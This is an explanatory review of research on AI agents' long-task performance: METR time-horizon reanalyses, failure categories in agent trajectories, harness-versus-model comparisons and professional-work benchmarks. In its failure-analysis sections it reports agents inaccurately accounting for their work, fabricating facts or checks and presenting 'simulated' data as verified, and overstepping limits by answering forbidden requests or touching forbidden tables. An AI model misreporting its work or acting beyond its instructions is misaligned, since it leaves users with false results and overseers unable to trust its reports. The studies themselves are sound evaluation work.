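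To check their statistical model, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. It did better than a standard logistic fit on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis changes the chart's early points more than its latest ones.

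Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed. Across all 26 models, 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from length alone.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. In his view, METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, while the hard tasks of each length shorten the true 80% horizon. A tenfold error seems unlikely because METR fits its curve to both easy and hard tasks, so the curve already reflects their average success rate at each length. Barry's alternative fits, which included a rolling average of the observed success rates that makes no assumption about difficulty, often lengthened the 80% horizon.

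Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record the models' relative capabilities well, even in the range where the conversion into minutes is doubtful.

This agreement might not hold for tasks that take people weeks. Difficulty could level off again or rise sharply at that length, and a standard logistic fit wouldn't reveal either change. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who adds longer tasks plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time before interpreting the horizons.

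### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact, but the times are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size probably make the longest horizons too long. A task listed at 20 hours may really take that long, or it may take 10 hours and be listed at 20 because the person was slow or the expert guessed too high. The longest times on the list are therefore more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. On average, the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but he can't rule out an effect as small as zero or as large as 60%. When he instead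 capped every task at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

Other choices lower the estimated horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%.

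It would be a larger problem if METR's professionals were consistently faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. Every horizon would be shorter if it were based on their times.

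### Why the growth rate is more reliable

An error that changes all the human times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, horizons of 4 and 8 hours become 2 and 4 hours, which is still one doubling. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed the horizons a lot.

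Even an error that affects only the long tasks has a limited effect on the estimated growth rate, because the horizons cover a wide range. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were only 6 hours, there would be 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.4 months.

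ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. If so, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Kwa also acknowledges that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the long tasks without measured times are consistently too high or too low.

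Rapid exponential growth on METR's kind of software tasks has therefore held up under reanalysis. Nguyen and Fithian, whose model doesn't use release dates, don't dispute it either. The rate is less certain, because it depends on the tasks and the starting date. With the version 1.1 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the November update is between these, so it isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration.

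Small differences in the growth rate change forecasts a lot. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. From 40 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027. The forecast also depends on month-long tasks resembling METR's current ones, but Kwa points out that most month-long work involves other people, while METR's original tasks are self-contained.

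The results also can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at reading the screen. Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

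In some areas, how long a task takes people barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR found only a weak relation for questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. It is possible to fit a curve to such data and calculate a 50% horizon, but the horizon would be little help in predicting which jobs the agent can do.

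## Finding why runs fail, and whether the model or the harness is to blame

A success curve shows how often an agent fails on tasks of a given length, but not why. A better model may help if the model planned badly, but even a much better model couldn't follow an instruction that the harness had cut from its context. Someone has to read the trajectories to tell these two causes apart.

### Reading a failed trajectory

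The most visible problem in a failed run often results from an earlier mistake. In the run at the simulated software firm where the agent waited 81 turns for a reply, Wang, Wen and colleagues place the first error that mattered before the wait, at the step where the agent decided to rename an account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for the real one.

After finding the error, a reader can check whether the agent could have noticed it and whether anything repaired it. In this run, the agent could have noticed the error because two later observations contained evidence of it. Nothing repaired it, and the account still had the wrong name when the run ended. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its history wouldn't have fixed the name, because the wrong name was in the chat system.

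The first error in a failed run isn't always the one that caused the failure. Duan and colleagues found that agents repair about half of their errors without help. A repaired error usually can't explain a failure. People reading the same run can also disagree about which error caused it to fail. In Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs, people marked the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues instead looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. Across 88 of these runs, the two methods picked the same step in 40. Wang, Wen and colleagues picked an earlier step in 37, usually because the agent had already written a false assumption into its plan and only acted on it at the decisive step.

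The best test of a suspected error is to correct it and continue the run from that point several times, then do the same without the correction. If the corrected runs succeed much more often, the error mattered. This requires many extra runs, so most studies rely on reading the transcripts alone.

### HORIZON's seven categories

Wang, Bai and colleagues sort the failures on HORIZON, their benchmark of lengthened tasks, into seven categories:

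| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent carries on as if it had worked. |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in the bowl of a different color, the agent puts it in the matching one. |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date. |
| Planning error | While moving a database, the agent deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. |
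| Catastrophic forgetting | Told never to touch the payments tables, the agent later proposes deleting an index on them. The instruction is still in its context. |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. |
| Memory limitation | While scrolling through a list of contributors, the agent loses the earlier figures because its history no longer fits in the context. |

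The last three are rare in short tasks. The others occur at any length but often get worse in long ones.

Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to the course of the run (environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors) and 27.5% to the agent's design (false assumptions, forgetting and memory limits). The split is less lopsided than it looks, because the first group contains four of the seven categories and would have 57% of the failures if they were spread evenly. The grouping is also debatable, since it counts a false assumption as a design problem, although a better model in the same harness might not make it.

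A language model assigned the labels after being checked against human labels on 40 failed runs. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the model and one of those experts. So the model can reproduce one expert's labels well, but a second expert would have labeled a fair number of the runs differently.

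Even if readers agreed perfectly on a label, that wouldn't prove they had identified the cause. When an agent proposes deleting an index on a forbidden table, one reader may call it forgetting and another may call it a bad plan, and both describe the same action. Wang, Bai and colleagues allow several labels per run for this reason. To show that forgetting was the cause, a researcher would have to repeat the instruction just before the agent acts and see whether it then leaves the table alone.

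The same label can also cover different causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues applied an older set of labels to their runs and marked 44 as "incorrect verification", meaning that an agent had approved something wrong. In 16 of the 44, the original error was a bad decision, and in another 16 an agent had made something up. In 6, the agents had received a garbled version of the task, so the check may have been accurate but applied to the wrong question. The other 6 began with a misread result or a defective brief. A stricter checker would help with only some of these failures.

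### Where errors enter

A November 2026 study by Wang, Wen and colleagues covers 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark. The first error that mattered typically came 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

In 42% of the runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had the information to make the right one. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped a result.

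In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the agent's error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The study includes only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. If an agent notices a contradiction and fixes its mistake, the run will often succeed and never enter the sample. The same limitation affects the study's finding that no response to a detected problem fully removed the error. The study defined the main error in each run as one whose consequences reached the final failure, so a complete repair was almost impossible by definition.

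For each run, the study also lists which remedies could have seen the error and reached whatever it had affected:

| Remedy | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| Requirements and permissions fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops a stalled agent | 40% |
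| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

Nobody reran the agents with any of these remedies, so the percentages estimate how many failed runs a remedy could apply to, not how many would then succeed. Anthropic's Claude did the labeling, and no person checked a sample of the labels. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the step Claude chose as the first error was within one step of the decisive step labeled by humans.

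### How the main failures arise

An agent can disregard an instruction that is still in its context because the instruction becomes a shrinking share of what the model reads. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, measured this kind of dilution on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. As a run went on, the context grew from about 5 earlier steps to about 30. The number of steps the agent needed for its current work grew only from 1.4 to 3.0, and the relevant share fell from 33% to 14%. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an email agent that was told never to answer requests from outside the organization but answered a polite one after hundreds of turns of routine internal mail.

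Early planning errors persist because the agent treats its plan as settled and builds on it. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' runs, agents often noticed they were going in circles and made a new plan, but they typically changed only the next action and kept the belief that had caused the loop, so it came back in a different form. Errors can also make later ones more likely through self-conditioning.

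State is lost when information the model needs is no longer in its input, whereas a model that forgets still has the information but doesn't use it. Most harnesses shorten a history that gets too long by deleting old messages or replacing them with a summary. If the summary leaves out who owns a file, the model can't take the owner into account later. Telling lost state from forgetting requires the exact text that the harness sent to the model at the step where the error occurred. If the text included the needed information, the model failed to use it; otherwise, the harness had removed the information or never supplied it.

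Agents also check their own work too little and too late. Shen and colleagues audited 193 trajectories (4,842 steps) from five combinations of model and harness. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted everything the agents wrote by purpose, such as planning, acting or checking. Checking made up at most 14% of the output in any combination. It was almost absent at the beginning and peaked just before the agent stopped, when an early mistake had already affected much of the work.

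Runs with more checking passed more often. When Shen and colleagues divided the trajectories into thirds by the share of checking, 36% passed in the lowest third and 74% in the highest. But success may cause checking as well as result from it. An agent that is still trying to install the software when time runs out has no working program to test. To find out how much checking helps, researchers have to add it to a harness and measure the difference.

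An agent can sometimes fix many of its failures once it is told what is wrong. In AgencyBench, a simulated user lists the criteria that the agent's work failed to meet. Li, Shi and colleagues report that a second round of this feedback raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28.1% to 53.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4% with the same help.

### Failures that no agent caused

Sometimes the harness alone causes the failure. In 26 of Who&When's 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Who&When's annotators blamed an agent other than the directing one in 21 of these 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent.

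Wang, Wen and colleagues found these crashes by searching the text of the logs, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's labels. A benchmark that doesn't record such crashes separately will count them as model errors.

Most harness effects are harder to see than a crash. A harness controls how much of a file the model sees, which tools it has and when its history gets shortened, and a poor choice may only make the model's mistakes more likely. Researchers can measure these effects by running the same models on the same tasks in several harnesses.

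### ShellBench

Koc and colleagues did this for ShellBench in November 2026, with 12 models, five harnesses and 100 everyday tasks. They tested three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and ran each task three times at each level. One model couldn't run in one harness without changes to the harness, which left 53,100 runs.

The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests people had made to personal AI assistants. Each task comes with a realistic clutter of files, typically 188, some of which are out of date. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a dinner. One restaurant appears as open in an old listing, but an email shows that it is closed for a private event. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, including safety criteria such as not revealing private information.

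The table shows the pass rates for the five best models and the weakest one, in percent:

| Model | Average | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 54.1 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
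| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 15.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Average of 11 models | 44.7 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.2 |

Average scores differ by almost 44 points between models, but by little more than 2 between harnesses. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, ranked first among the harnesses by a hundredth of a point.

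Koc and colleagues split each score into the effects of the model, the harness and their combination. GPT-6.1 Sol averages 61.4% across harnesses, and scores in Claude Code average 1.8 points below the overall average. If these effects simply added up, GPT-6.1 Sol would score 59.6% in Claude Code. It scored 53.2%, and the 6.4-point difference comes from how this model and harness work together, plus chance. Across the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores, the harness for 0.36% and the combination for 4.0%.

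The 95.7% depends heavily on which models the researchers included. A weak model such as GPT-6 Luna adds a lot of variation between models, but someone choosing among the leading ones wouldn't consider it. Among the five best models, the model explains 65.6% of the variation, the harness 16.5% and the combination of the two about 18%. The top three average within 1.1 points of each other, while GPT-6.1 Sol varies by 11.5 points between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code, so which model is better depends on the harness.

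The tasks are also short. A typical run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so there was little time for the history to outgrow the context window or for an early plan to become outdated. ShellBench therefore provides little evidence of how well harnesses manage memory over several hours.

Some of the harness effect comes from the scoring criteria. Of 531 attempts at the dinner task, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files they had relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place among the harnesses to first.

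The judge also adds some noise. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the comparison, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. People checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria and confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its fails. When it graded the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

### Consistency and safety on ShellBench

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. In three attempts per task, it passed at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task, the last two figures would be 95% and 24%. It therefore nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, much like GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks. The average over all combinations of model and harness was 44.4% for single attempts and 28.2% for passing all three.

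The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of all runs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 12.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) still failed on safety.

Not all of these failures involved a harmful action. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often, in 79.5% of attempts, requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails, so the criterion partly measures completeness. On another task, though, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost the user money.

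The model again mattered more than the harness, explaining 75.5% of the variation in safety failures compared with 4.7%.

### Native and foreign harnesses

AgencyBench gives a very different impression of how much harnesses matter. Li, Shi and colleagues ran several models on 10 of its 32 scenarios in their own harness and in development kits from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
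|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 20.5 points higher in Anthropic's harness than in the researchers' harness. It beat GPT-5.2 by almost 18 points in Anthropic's harness but lost to it in the other two harnesses. Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that models do best in their own company's harness, probably because their training suits its tools and prompts.

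The evidence that models generally do better in their own developer's harness is weak. It comes mainly from one model on 10 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's gain of 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit could easily be luck. In the much larger ShellBench experiment, the three Claude models scored only about 1 point higher in Claude Code than their average over all harnesses, and the three OpenAI models scored about 2 points higher in Codex. The disadvantage in a competitor's harness was larger, with the OpenAI models losing 4 to 8 points in Claude Code, where they made two to three times as many tool calls as usual.

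A harness that suits one type of task may also do badly on another. Shen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses, Terminus 2 and a plain loop of reasoning and acting. The plain loop did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 57.3% compared with 52.8%. But on 51 hard software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it completed 27.5%, compared with 64.7% for Terminus 2. With a different model, Qwen3.7-Plus, the two harnesses were within 4 points of each other on the same 51 tasks.

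### Dividing the work

If a long, mixed history makes agents worse, it seems natural to split a task into parts and give each part to a *subagent*, a separate agent with a fresh context. The main agent then receives only the subagent's result, not the full record of how it got there.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't reliably help. Shen and colleagues compared a single agent with six designs for teams of agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The teams went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages they sent each other were irrelevant to the recipient. With ordinary subagents, the model completed 52.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 17.6% of the 51 software tasks, compared with 57.3% and 27.5% as a single agent in the plain loop.

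Subagents do better when the main agent knows exactly what to give them and what it will get back. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. An agent can either load a skill into its own context or hand the work to a subagent that has the skill. With the original folders, which rarely specified inputs and outputs, loading the skill worked at least as well as using a subagent for every model. With new folders that did specify them, subagents did better, and the smaller models gained most.

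Using subagents took considerably more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information that the subagents couldn't see. With the stronger models, subagents shortened the longest context on more than 80% of tasks. The researchers had made the new folders from successful attempts at the same tasks, so the result may not hold for skills that someone writes before seeing a solution.

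Shen and colleagues' own system, GAD, splits a task only when the agent requests it. Each part keeps the original instruction and has its own completion conditions, and the result must pass a separate check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAD completed 71.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, 14.6 percentage points more than the best of three single-agent harnesses. It completed only one more of the 51 software tasks than Terminus 2.

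To isolate the effect of splitting, the researchers reran the 39 tasks that GAD had split, without letting it split them. The number completed fell from 22 to 13. The comparison is fairly direct because the model and the rest of the harness stayed the same, but with only one run per task, some of the difference could be due to chance.

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested splitting and final checking separately on 104 everyday tasks with the model GLM-5.2. The score is the average share of available points:

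| Version | Score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 min |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 min |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 min |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 min |

Together, the two remedies recovered about a fifth of the missing points and nearly doubled the time. The final check seems more efficient than splitting, since it brought the same gain and added only two minutes, but some of that gain is probably chance. The check led to repairs in just 3.9% of cases, or about four tasks. A gain of 0.033 over 104 tasks equals about three and a half full scores, so four repairs could explain it only if nearly every one raised a task's score from zero to full.

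This is also much less than the 74% of failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues thought an independent judge could catch. The tasks differ, and a check at the end comes too late for some errors. But a checker that could see a mistake may still miss it, and the agent may not be able to fix it.

Zheng and colleagues kept their system for summarizing and storing earlier work switched on in every version, because without it the agent overflowed its context or lost its results and couldn't finish. Once a task is too long for the context, the agent needs some way of managing memory, but how good it has to be is an open question.

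### Whether better models alone will close the gap

Wang, Bai and colleagues also support their claim that larger models won't be enough by noting that planning errors, forgetting and memory limits account for a substantial part of the failures. But these categories don't show which remedy would work. A better model may make fewer planning errors and follow old instructions more reliably without any change to the harness. Memory limitation is the only category that clearly calls for a better harness, and even there a model with a larger context would help.

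Later results contradict the strongest form of the claim. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in the same harness, where each had to find and carry out 120 tasks hidden in employees' mail, chats and files. Scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, so changing only the model could triple the score. The rise from 3% to 53% over three model releases in ViBench 2.0 also suggests that the model matters.

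The kind of failure also changed with the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never found half of the 120 tasks. Mid-level models found most of the tasks but often stopped before doing the work. The strongest models failed mainly while doing the work, especially in business software. A list of failure types from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, the models Wang, Bai and colleagues tested, may therefore be a poor guide to how late-2026 models fail.

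A newer model isn't always better. In an expanded version of ShellBench, with 19 models and 84,600 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, below the older GPT-6 Astra's 62.5%. At the highest reasoning effort, however, the newer model scored higher, at 66.4% compared with 64.3%.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a harness can still add a lot to what a given model achieves. GAD's gain of 14.6 points is one example, and in HandsOffBench the better harness raised the best subtask rate from 31.5% to 38.5%. But neither harness made the model reliable. On the evidence so far, better models have produced the larger gains, and the harness matters most when the leading models have similar scores or the task no longer fits in the context.

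Companies improve their models and harnesses at the same time, and may train one to suit the other, so it is hard to measure how much of the progress came from models alone. A fair test would run an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness, on the same long tasks and with the same budget. If the new model did nearly as well in the old harness as in the new one, most of the gain would be due to the model, but if it did well only in the new harness, the gain would depend on using the two together.

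## What a completion rate says about handing over real work

A low completion rate may mean that agents fail too often for anyone to leave them alone with a long task. It may also reflect how designers make benchmarks hard, by changing or discarding tasks that current models can do. The first scores are therefore low, and they climb as newer models come out.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

Benchmark designers have good reason to avoid easy tasks, because a benchmark that every model passes can't show which one is best. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people.

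Li and colleagues set the difficulty of the command-line tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench by repeatedly running DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute limit and adjusting the tasks until they were challenging but still possible. They generated 120 candidates and kept 46. In the published results, the same model passed three of the 46, or 6.5%.

That rate depends on what the model can do, when the developers stopped adjusting the tasks, and which candidates they kept. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on all 120 candidates would have been 64% if it had passed the 74 discarded ones, and 2.5% if it had failed all 74. Li and colleagues describe the selection as a filter for quality, so the discarded tasks weren't necessarily easy.

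Selecting tasks that a model failed lowers its score more when the model's results are consistent from run to run. Suppose a designer runs a model once on 100 tasks and keeps the 50 it fails. If the model always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, it will score 0% when rerun on those 50. If it instead has a 50% chance of passing each task, it will score about 50%, because it failed those tasks by chance. In either case, another model with the same overall ability but different strengths could do well on the selected tasks.

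DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't seem to have suffered more than other models from the tuning. It tied for fourth among 17 models, and the average pass rate was 6.4%. The tasks were hard for almost every model, so the low scores show that these agents couldn't finish some terminal work in 90 minutes. We can't infer how common such work is, because the tasks weren't a random sample of what people do at a terminal.

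### Rates on work from real jobs

Selection is less of a problem when the tasks come from people's jobs. *Agents' Last Exam*, published in June 2026 by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work. More than 250 experts helped develop it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers required each task to match professional practice, take an expert substantial time and have a result a program could check. For example, they would reject applying a color filter to a video as too small a task. They would accept moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching its color to the new video.

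None of these requirements is that models fail the task. Even so, the best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed only 24.0% of the roughly 150 public tasks. The same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. The researchers divided the public tasks into three overlapping groups:

| Group | Tasks | Fully completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
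| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2 |

No system completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the Last-Exam group. This is partly due to selection, since the group consists of the hardest tasks, on which most agents score zero. The Full-Spectrum group is a better guide because the researchers built it to cover every field. The best agent completed 13 of its 55 tasks (23.6%), and so failed about three quarters of a broad sample of professional work.

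The researchers classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the agent mostly lacked knowledge of the field, so the length of the tasks may not have been the main reason it failed. Agents also tended to write their own scripts even when a task called for specialized graphical software.

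The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, is useful for a different reason: researchers have tested more than a year of new models on it. It consists of 240 self-contained freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to a page of the same name by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

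Human evaluators compare each piece of work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good, judged by what a client would accept. The table gives the best rates from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, except for November. The November rate comes from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which cites Anthropic's figures. The last column is calculated from the rates.

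| When | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Choosing hard projects could explain why the first completion rate was low, but not why later systems completed 16 times as many projects. The agents improved, but not only because the models were better. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would. It also set a spending limit of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models, because Claude Fable 5's tokens cost more.

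Both explanations of low rates are therefore partly right. An agent that produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects was unreliable in practice. But anyone who still relied on that figure a year later would have badly underestimated the best agents, although even an agent with a rate of 41.3% fails on most projects.

An agent's completion rate also varies widely between sets of professional tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the same model at 73.5% on APEX-Agents, which covers multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. A business would learn little from a rate measured on work unlike its own, such as a law firm using the Remote Labor Index score or an animation studio using the APEX-Agents score.

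A client also can't assume that short jobs are safe to hand over. METR found that success rates fell as software tasks got longer, but that pattern doesn't hold across freelance work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. Agents finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

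### Why agents may do worse at work than on benchmarks

A benchmark task usually comes with a clear statement of what to produce and all the files needed to produce it. OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, is typical. *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on another benchmark of professional work, notes that expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks as well specified. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a whole profession.

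At work, someone has to find out what the task is before doing it. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 of Epoch AI's own tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard in a later round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

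Eleven tasks from one organization are a small sample, and the people who set the standard were judging their own replacements. But they would also have used the work, which is rarely true of a benchmark's graders.

Automatic checks can also make agents look better than they are. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to the code's quality and to violations of their projects' conventions. If the same rejection rate held for an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks, maintainers would accept its work on only 30%. Some of the rejected changes might need only minor edits, though, and maintainers reject some human contributions too.

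Replacing the tests with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the files in professional software, and calibrated it on older models' work. On newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

About two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects the judge accepted were bad, even assuming it accepted every good one. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. A judge can detect this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model, which requires the same computer skills that agents lack. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress.

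Some work produces results that neither a program nor a judge can easily check. METR included such tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

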